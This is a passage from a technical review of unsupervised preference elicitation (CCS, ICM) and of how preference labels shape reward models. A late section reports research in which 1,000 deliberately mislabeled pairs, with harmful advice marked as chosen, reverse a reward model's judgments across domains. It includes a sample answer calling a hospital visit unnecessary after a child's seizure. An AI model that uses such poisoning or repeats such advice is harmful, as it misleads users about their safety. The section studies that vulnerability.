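Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS uses the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) rather than the text it would write. For a preference pair, the question could be whether response A is better than response B. A program writes out the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the hidden state at the end of each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and does the same for "No", which removes most of the effect of the answer word.

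Next, CCS trains a probe, a very small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The probe estimates the probability $p^+$ that the "Yes" version is true and the probability $p^-$ that the "No" version is true. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. The procedure needs no labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

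Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features have it too. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a pair, such as whether response A is the longer one. It only has to output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when A is longer, and the reverse when it isn't. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent, or salient, in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes the most salient difference left, after the subtraction has removed the answer word, is the knowledge that the researcher wants.

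The loss also doesn't determine which answer is the true one. Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every pair leaves it unchanged, so a probe that always picks the worse response does as well as one that always picks the better. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of choosing whichever direction scores higher against the true labels. This takes very little supervision, but the chosen probe then can't score below chance on the data used for the choice.

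Later tests on preferences have had mixed results. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler probe, which took the difference between the two hidden states for each pair and found the direction along which these differences varied most. With Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, this label-free probe and a probe trained on labels both had F1 scores (a measure similar to accuracy) of about 0.8. Human judges agree with each other about 80% of the time on these comparisons. On datasets about text quality and common sense, the label-free probes did better than prompting the model for a judgment, for every model except Qwen2.5-0.5B. Probing a small model usually worked better than prompting a much larger one from the same family.

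Prompting therefore doesn't use everything a model represents. But all the models in this study had gone through post-training, usually including preference learning, which may be why response quality was so salient in them. CCS did much worse with a base model, scoring 53.0% on the Alpaca comparisons described below.

A method can also train without labels but rely on them elsewhere. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward probe without human labels for models that process images and text, but uses a labeled benchmark to choose which layer of the network to probe. When used to pick the best of several answers, the probe beat a majority vote by 7 to 11 points in some settings, but a judge based on log-likelihood did equally well there without any training.

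### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) adds a stronger requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that the model can predict from one another. They turn each preference pair into a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and label it True or False. For a set $D$ of $N$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

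$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

To calculate one term, the program puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt, adds example $i$, and reads off the probability of its label. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can recognize and continue. Random labels score badly because the other examples don't help the model predict any one label.

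Unfortunately, marking every claim True is also a very predictable pattern. ICM therefore counts contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$ as well. For preferences, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

with $\alpha$ usually starting at 50. On the preference data, removing the count of contradictions almost always led to the useless solution with one label everywhere.

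Even 100 claims have about $10^{30}$ possible labelings, so ICM builds up a good one gradually. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, either new or already labeled, and gives it the label the model assigns the higher probability, given the current labeled set. If the new label contradicts another, ICM tries the consistent combinations for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score $U$. It then compares $U$ before and after the change. It accepts any increase, and it accepts a decrease of size $|\Delta|$ with probability $e^{-|\Delta|/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. Accepting decreases early in the search lets ICM escape from a poor set of labels.

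The separate repair step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With $\alpha=50$, a contradiction lowers the score by only 2 points, since the sum counts it once in each direction. A drop of 0.04 in the total log-probability has the same effect.

### One step with three pairs

Suppose two pairs, the one about why bread rises and another about how to remove a coffee stain, already have labels that favor the informative answer. The search now adds a third pair, on what causes tides, with the answers "The moon's gravity pulls on the oceans" and "Water moves". To keep the arithmetic short, each pair has a single label, and all the probabilities are invented.

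| | Before the step | Informative tides answer labeled better | Empty tides answer labeled better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bread label | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the stain label | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the tides label | – | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.02 | −0.73 | −3.00 |
| Score with $\alpha=50$ | −51.1 | −36.7 | −149.8 |

Given the labels for bread and the stain, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the informative tides answer being better, so ICM proposes that label. The new label adds a negative term to the sum but makes the two older labels easier to predict. The score rises by 14.4, so ICM accepts the label. The opposite label would have lowered the score by 98.7, a change that ICM would accept about once in 19,000 attempts at the starting temperature.

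Reversing all three labels would also produce a pattern, in which the less informative answer always wins. A good language model could learn this pattern from enough examples and then predict each label confidently. The wording of the claims is the main thing that counts against this pattern, because the reversed labels are harder to predict for a model that associates "more helpful" with informative answers.

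*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labeling as ways to find answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, or equivalently, answers that take few bits to describe given the model. It argues that the pretrained model is the best available starting point for choosing between possible labelings. But a coherent set of answers may still be wrong, because a widespread misconception can take as few bits to describe as the truth.

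### Results on Alpaca comparisons

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of responses to user requests from Alpaca, using the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. ICM labeled about 2,000 training examples, and they used these labels either as worked examples in a prompt or for fine-tuning. They measured accuracy on 933 test examples against the majority verdict of four people on each.

Prompting the base model without examples scored about 50%, training on human labels scored 65.5%, and ICM scored 68.0%. ICM's 2.5-point lead is small for a test of this size, since Hoeffding's inequality gives each figure a margin of 4.4 points. The human training labels were also lower in quality than the test labels, because only one person had judged each training pair. Matching the score from human labels is still notable for a method that uses none.

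ICM also did much better than prompting a released chat model, but we can't learn much about preference training from this comparison. The chat model was given no worked examples of the task, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, that as far as they know its developers had not trained it directly on the tasks in the test.

In a more informative control experiment, the researchers changed some of ICM's labels at random to produce another set with the same accuracy. Models given these labels did considerably worse than models given ICM's original labels. The mistakes in ICM's labels apparently fit the model's own understanding of the task, which makes them less disruptive than random errors.

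### From labels to a reward model and an assistant

In a larger experiment, the team used ICM with Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 pairs of responses. They trained a first reward model on these pairs, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The pairs came from the preference data for the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Anthropic had selected the prompts and responses, even though ICM did not use the human labels.

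The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the same kind of data with human labels. Neither score is very high. Length-normalized likelihood from the Qwen2.5 7B base model did about as well, though on a different selection of RewardBench pairs.

The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained with ICM's reward model won 60% of comparisons against the human-supervised one, as scored by the reward model used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant.

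In a later revision of the paper, ICM measures predictability by fine-tuning on part of the data and relabeling the rest, which lets it handle more and longer examples. With 5,000 unlabeled pairs, the reward model built on Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 69% on RewardBench, and the one built on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 79%. Each did better than the same model trained on only 512 human labels.

ICM did slightly better than 5,000 human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the human labels did better on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two hard test sets, one of adversarial chat pairs and one of math problems. Most of the reward models were close to chance there, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on the human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues had expected ICM to fall behind where the model's existing abilities limited performance.

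### Judges that train themselves

Prompted judges can also improve a great deal without new human verdicts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), from Meta, creates pairs of responses so that the better one is known in advance. A model answers an instruction, then answers an altered version of it, and the second answer should be a worse reply to the original instruction. The judge explains its choice for each pair. The researchers fine-tune it on the explanations that reach the intended verdict, then repeat the process with the improved judge.

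The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same setup reached 85.6% with 10,000 human annotations from the HelpSteer2 dataset. These gains show how much a prompted judge can improve, though this model had already had preference training.

The method of making pairs also determines which response counts as worse. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images. For questions with a fixed answer, it treats the majority answer as correct. For open-ended questions, it inserts errors into a response. Training on these inserted errors gives a judge practice in finding errors, but not in choosing between two accurate answers that differ in tone or depth.

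### Attempts to reproduce ICM

In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to rerun ICM on the Alpaca data with the published code (*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*). The labels it produced reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the program finished a batch of 256 examples. The original team confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels, which a method meant for unlabeled data cannot fairly use.

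ICM was also slow. Checking a new label requires predicting every label already in the set again, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors.

Shrivastava and colleagues then tested simpler methods, which recovered nearly all of ICM's success on Alpaca. One worked example with a random label brought the base model within 1 point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. A random label doesn't indicate which response is better, so the example must have helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give. They also found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which Llama models usually follow with a number, and that removing it improved accuracy.

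Unaided prompting therefore scored 50% largely because the model had trouble with the format. This also weakens the ICM paper's argument that Llama had not seen the benchmark's answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues cite the near-chance results without examples as evidence, but a model that had seen the answers could still score near chance if it had trouble with the format.

On math and factual questions, random labels helped less. Shrivastava and colleagues got most of the remaining improvement by removing contradictions and bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as worked examples for the next. Across the datasets, these methods together recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correct ones. The results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, need extra caution because its consistency rule groups answers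 by their true labels, which leaks information to any method that enforces the rule.

These methods kept up with correct labels only on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing, while some fell to 50–55%. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They think larger training runs teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knows.

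### When the model can't guess the preference

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM had to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, labeled that poem as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM scored no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B can recognize the word "sun", but nothing in the task connected the word with quality.

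A coherent set of labels that agrees with people's choices is good evidence that the model represents the distinction and that the distinction is salient under the given description. Coherence alone can't show that the labels match the distinction people meant, because labels that favor long answers or formal language can be equally coherent.

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when an irrelevant feature is more salient than the one requested in the prompt. They studied true-or-false questions, not preferences, and replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. When they added a character to math problems who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods, including CCS, lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

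More worryingly, when the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. Labels for response pairs could similarly match length or formatting better than correctness when those features are more salient. Running ICM on RM-Bench's hard comparisons would test this.

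The methods were also overconfident about questions with no objective answer. On a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, they often gave the opinions scores about as extreme as those for the math. For preferences, such a method might strongly favor one response in a pair even when people are evenly divided. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because the people most likely to use a label-free method have no labels to check it against.

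### Coherent labels for different groups of people

When people want different things, several sets of preference labels can be coherent at once. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label examples for particular personas, such as a nationality, a political group or a preferred conversation style. One of their datasets contains pairs of responses and four types of user, including one who wants direct, concise facts and another who wants an empathetic coach. A Llama 3.1 70B chat model used the labeled examples to predict each persona's choices on new pairs. It was right 78.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 79.2% with the true ones.

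The chat model had been through preference training, but the result shows that a base model's label-free judgments can be about as useful as real labels once someone has described whose preferences matter. As in the original paper, equally accurate but less coherent labels worked less well, by about 8 points on two sets of survey questions and by less on the response pairs.

ICM didn't work for every group. In a survey covering many countries, its examples gave no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions worse for Brazil. In American surveys, they helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with Independents. With OLMo-3-7B, a smaller model, ICM's examples lowered performance on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that pretraining data may contain too little about some groups. For these groups, they found that adding human labels on the questions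 where the model was least certain improved predictions substantially more than adding the same number on arbitrary questions.

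## What changes when preference labels are added

Correct labels kept improving accuracy at a scale where label-free methods mostly stopped gaining. An ideal test of what labels add would use one base model, one set of pairs and one scoring method, and vary only the number of labels. Each study below departs from this design in some way. One reason is that a reward model's head is random before training, so its initial scores aren't a useful baseline.

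### The same pairs before and after labels

Three comparisons come fairly close to testing the same model before and after reward-model training. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS both as a prompted judge of summaries and as the starting point for a reward model. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs of forum answers and tested it on RewardBench, where Li had measured the base version's likelihoods. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) scored 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and with a reward model that the developer Skywork had built from it.

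| Starting model | Test pairs | Before these labels | Reward model | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | Reddit summaries | 62.7% (prompted judgment) | 79.3% | human comparisons of summaries |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RewardBench | 72.6% (likelihood) | 84.4% | 800,000 pairs of forum answers |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | sound and harmful advice | 75.2% (likelihood) | 100% | 26 million curated pairs |

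Accuracy is 12 to 25 percentage points higher when preference labels are added. The Qwen figures come from different selections of RewardBench pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a released assistant, so its 75.2% isn't the accuracy of a model without preference training.

A larger problem is that the results in all three rows could be explained in two ways. The labels may have taught the model more about response quality, which would favor creation, or the new head may just be a better readout of existing knowledge than a likelihood or a verdict, which would favor selection.

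### Training only a small probe

Freezing the language model helps separate these explanations. If the labels are used only to train a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the classifier's accuracy has to come from information those states already contain. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tried this on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a fine-tuned model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token.

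Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, which gave 2,048 numbers per reply. A linear probe learned to weight the differences between these averages for the chosen and rejected replies in 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs. On 8,000 other pairs, it picked the chosen reply 61.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Always picking the longer reply scored 51.8%, and a rule combining length with the size of the hidden states scored 52.9%. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%.

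The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported much higher figures of 84.5% for the linear probe and 95.2% for a larger nonlinear evaluator. Kirin has since withdrawn both. The evaluator's test had always put the chosen reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favor the first reply. In a rerun, it scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging over both orders gives 64.7%.

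The linear probe's error came from how the data was split into training and test sets. Each pair produced two rows, the difference between the replies and its negative, and these could land in different sets. A linear probe that has learned one row automatically gets the other right. Splitting by pair removed this advantage, but the second version of the paper then made the probe look too weak, at 56.5%. It cut off the ends of long conversations, the only place where the two inputs in a pair differ, which made the inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Kirin's scoring rule counted these pairs as errors, along with 34 others whose texts were identical to begin with.

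The corrected result gives some support to selection. Older base models scored only 50% to 53% on HH-RLHF by length-normalized likelihood, so Ouro's hidden states seem to contain information about preference that those likelihoods didn't show. Fine-tuning probably isn't the main source of that information, because under the second version's flawed procedure, the base Ouro model scored 55.5% and the fine-tuned one 56.5%, a difference within sampling error.

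But 61.5% is a weak signal, and a probe could reach it without a concept of a better response. With 32,000 labels, the probe can learn to combine many features that happen to correlate with the raters' choices, such as politeness or the presence of a refusal.

### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Training the whole network usually gives higher accuracy, and more labels help, but with diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their preference models' accuracy on helpfulness comparisons in 2022:

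$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 point, and a model ten times larger gains 1.6 points.

For a model of Ouro's size and 32,000 comparisons, the formula gives 68%. That is 3 to 7 points above Kirin's small readouts, and the gap might roughly indicate what labels add by changing the network itself. But the models and the mix of pairs differ, and a better readout of the frozen states could close some of the gap. The formula also isn't general. On the summarization data, the learning curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and the researchers found it difficult to make simple predictions.

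In a more recent study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as reward models, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, and its score served as the "gold" reward. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The researchers measured how much higher the gold reward was for its choices than for the average response.

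With $M$ comparisons, the largest gain closely followed $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

Such a fast start might suggest that the labels quickly select a concept the model already has. The theory behind the curve shows why this doesn't follow. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it assumes that the learner knows nothing about them before seeing labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ suits any given prompt. The best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the possible gain has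 a similar limit:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ limits the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen responses and the original model. When $K$ is large enough not to matter, gains slow down because new best responses get harder to find as more responses are compared, so a learner with no prior concept of quality would also show diminishing returns.

Adding labels in the experiment also added prompts and training steps. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Part of the early improvement may come from the extra training steps or more varied prompts. The curve shows gains in gold reward rather than ranking accuracy, and it has no point for zero labels.

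Wang and colleagues went much further, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. The label in each pair came from the site's votes. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, and the results depended on the kind of test:

- On adversarial pairs, where the rejected response looks good but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
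- On pairs with an objectively correct answer, larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On pairs that reflect the subjective preferences of people or AI judges, more data brought no clear improvement.

The objective tests support selection, since labels seem to help there only when the model is capable enough to tell which answer is right. The adversarial tests fit a simple version of selection less well, because improvement continued into the millions of pairs, when a few thousand might be enough if the labels only had to identify a concept the model already had. Forum votes are noisy, though, so finding the right direction among thousands of internal features may take a lot of data. The loss can also fall because the model becomes more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly.

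Wang and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in style explains the results on the subjective tests. Their models became more neutral about style as training went on, while some of those tests favor longer or more elaborate answers.

During training of the 72B model, the loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million preference pairs. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model found a more general representation of preference. If so, preference training would have created something the pretrained model lacked. But this happened in one training run, and the optimizer or the data could also have caused the sudden change in the loss and gradients.

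### Labels from other subjects

Labels from one source can partly replace labels from another. In 2021, Askell and colleagues added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons. It used public data that already contained judgments: votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. The team then fine-tuned the models on summaries, continuations of passages and ethical questions. With only 500 or 5,000 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage raised the average accuracy of large models considerably.

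The same paper compared training a model on preferences with training it to imitate good examples. Preference training worked better than imitation when answers could be ranked by quality, as summaries can, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong. Preference labels may therefore be most useful for teaching degrees of quality.

The extra stage helps, which shows that something general carries over from forum votes to other judgments. But the votes are also preference labels, so training on them could have created the general concept that training on the later labels used.

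Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. The model trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, and the one trained on votes from its mathematics board alone scored 83.3%. On RM-Bench, the mathematics model scored slightly higher, at 75.0% against 72.5%.

Votes on mathematical answers contain very little information about refusing dangerous requests or answering everyday questions. It is hard to see how they could have worked so well unless the model already connected good mathematical answers with good answers in general. This is some of the stronger evidence for selection, although both benchmarks include mathematics, and features such as clarity and completeness could explain part of the transfer.

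Preference labels can also teach a model a standard that differs from the benchmark's. Training on the same number of Quora pairs gave 69.0% on RewardBench, lower than the 72.6% that Li measured for likelihood alone, though Li used a different selection of pairs. Answers may become popular on Quora for reasons that don't count on RewardBench.

Another way to use fewer labels is to train on unlabeled data first. *GRAM* describes a reward model that learns from large amounts of unlabeled data and then from labeled comparisons. According to its abstract, the model needs little or no further fine-tuning for new tasks. This is also consistent with selection, but it doesn't show what ordinary pretraining provides, because the first stage is additional training designed for reward modeling.

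### Identical labels, different values

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that models trained on the same preference labels ended up with different preferences. The labels therefore don't fully determine a model's concept of a good response.

Their method has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a short question. This finds the highest- and lowest-rated one-token answers without sampling any text. In earlier work, some of the same researchers asked reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The top-scoring answers were variations of "Love" for a model built on Google's Gemma and variations of "Freedom" for one that the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data.

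To see whether this was part of a broader pattern, the study examined ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and scored words from a dictionary developed by psychologists. The dictionary distinguishes words about agency, or individual goals ("success", "freedom"), from words about communion, or relationships ("love", "friendship").

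When asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, which a general tendency to score certain words highly can't explain. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma models' top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

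A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so those results might reflect how the models process the words rather than a difference in values.

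#### The same difference before reward training

The researchers then looked for the difference in the language models themselves by comparing the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns in both models' vocabularies. The instruct versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, with agency words scoring higher in Llama and communion words scoring higher in Gemma. The base versions, which had no preference training, showed it too.

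They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The log-ratio of any two models' probabilities defines one, but very rare tokens distort it. If Llama gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a million and Gemma gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability:

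$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's. The meaningless token now scores about 0.000003, while a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35. Across the whole shared vocabulary, "Freedom" had the highest score for the instruct versions of the two small models. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of instruct models they tested, with Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters and Llama models of up to 70 billion, and the gap generally grew with model size.

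#### How long the difference lasts

To see whether preference labels would close the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, with identical data and settings. In a run with 77,000 pairs from a Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed at first, then stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed.

When the training was repeated with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the source of the labels made little difference, but adding more pairs reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 were needed to offset it. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favored communion more strongly than Gemma's, and that gap remained even at 106,000 pairs. Some published reward models based on Llama and Gemma also kept a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, which may be because their training method is designed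 to preserve part of the original language model.

These results contradict the strongest form of the creation account, in which labels give the model a concept of quality it previously lacked. Where preference data contain little information, as is probably the case for the greatest thing in the world, the reward model seems to keep the tendencies of its starting model. Labels can weaken those tendencies, so pretraining alone doesn't determine the outcome.

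The support for selection is less direct. An inherited leaning toward "Freedom" isn't a concept of a better response, and a high probability for a word doesn't imply a preference for what the word stands for. The reward models also started from instruct versions, so some of their leanings may have come from earlier preference labels. The matching pattern in the base models makes pretraining a likely source, but no reward model in the experiment started from a base model. Training the network through a small set of added weights may also have made the original tendencies harder to change.

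### A thousand labels that reverse a reward model

Training a language model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash tested whether the same thing happens to reward models. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to generate 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and 1,000 to financial ones. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, which they labeled as chosen.

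In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. Both answers identify it as a febrile seizure, but the harmful one describes a hospital visit as generally unnecessary, while the sound one recommends that a doctor see the child the same day. A different model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the 799 test pairs, which cover eight domains.

Before this training, the Skywork reward model preferred the harmful answer in none of the 799 pairs. After one pass through the medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 87.6%. For the financial pairs, the paper reports 95.5% in some places and 97.6% in others, and its results for the eight domains average 97.6%.

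The reversal spread well beyond the training domain. With medical labels, the model preferred harmful answers in 100% of pairs about home safety, 97% about legal matters and 83% about finance, but only 55% about relationships. With financial labels, the rate was at least 90% in every domain.

#### What the pairs taught

The labels apparently taught the model to prefer bad advice that sounds reasonable, rather than harm in general. Its accuracy on the Safety section of RewardBench 2 fell from 96.3% to 85.3% with medical labels and to 89.8% with financial ones, so it still judged most examples correctly. On pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer in 17% of cases with medical labels and 37% with financial ones.

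A control experiment helps rule out damage from the training itself. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. The resulting model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of test pairs, but in 22% of the medical ones. They note that the politer answers were often less specific and that the harmful answers tended to be more reassuring, so a preference for polite answers may overlap slightly with a preference for harmful ones.

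The model's hidden states show how so few labels could have such a large effect. The reward depends on the angle between the hidden state at the last token and a fixed direction given by the scalar head, and it is positive when the angle is below 90°. Before the new training, the angle averaged 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, and their average rewards differed by about 37 points. The politeness training shrank the gap between the angles from 14.9° to 1.2° but left sound answers ahead. Training on the harmful labels reversed the order, putting harmful answers ahead by 1.1° to 1.4°. Each degree changes the reward by about 2.5 points, so a very small rotation was enough to decide the ranking.

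Medical labels could reverse legal and home-safety judgments, which strongly suggests that the model already grouped harmful advice from different domains together. Selection is therefore the better explanation for the effect of these thousand labels. But the model had already learned from the 26 million pairs described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and those labels could have created the grouping, so the experiment is weak evidence about what pretraining provides. It also covers two reward models from one developer, with nearly every setup run only once.

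#### Why likelihoods moved less

Puri and Prakash trained the original language models on the same pairs, either by imitating the harmful answers or with DPO. They then ranked the answers in each test pair by length-normalized likelihood. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Model and labels | Language model before | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model after |
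|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The change from 24.8% to 87.6% does not measure the effect of the medical labels. The first figure comes from ranking responses by their likelihood under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a released assistant. The second comes from the scalar reward of a different model, which started at 0%.

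The researchers conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to reversal than language models. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because training affects the two scores very differently. A slight rotation at one token can reverse a scalar reward, while a likelihood still reflects everything the model had learned about the wording of both answers.

DPO only adds to whatever preference the model had before. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here, a difference of 1 in implicit reward shifts the log-ratio between two answers by 10. The test answers average about 175 tokens, so the length-normalized difference changes by only about 0.06, which may be too little to reverse the ranking. Ranking the same pairs by implicit reward would be a fairer comparison with the reward model, but the paper reports only likelihoods. Imitation is at a further disadvantage because it uses only the harmful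 answers.

The likelihood results still offer some evidence about where the grouping came from. After DPO on medical pairs alone, Llama's preference for harmful answers in the other seven domains reached 66.6%. This model had not been trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs, so some connection between harmful advice in different domains probably existed before that reward-model training. It is unclear whether the connection came from pretraining or from Meta's own preference labels. One could find out by training a new reward model from the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a thousand correctly labeled medical pairs and testing it on the other domains.

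## Whether preference labels create a concept or select one

Training a reward model on a thousand medical preference labels reversed its judgments about law and home safety. The model may already have had a single concept of harmful advice, which the labels selected. Or harmful advice on different subjects may share several smaller features, such as a soothing tone or a missing warning, and the labels may only have changed how much each feature counted, without creating or selecting a concept.

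### Three accounts and what they predict

A feature here is any quantity that a base model already computes from a prompt and a response, such as politeness, length or the presence of an error. The accounts differ in how the trained reward $r$ relates to the full set of features $f_1,\dots,f_k$.

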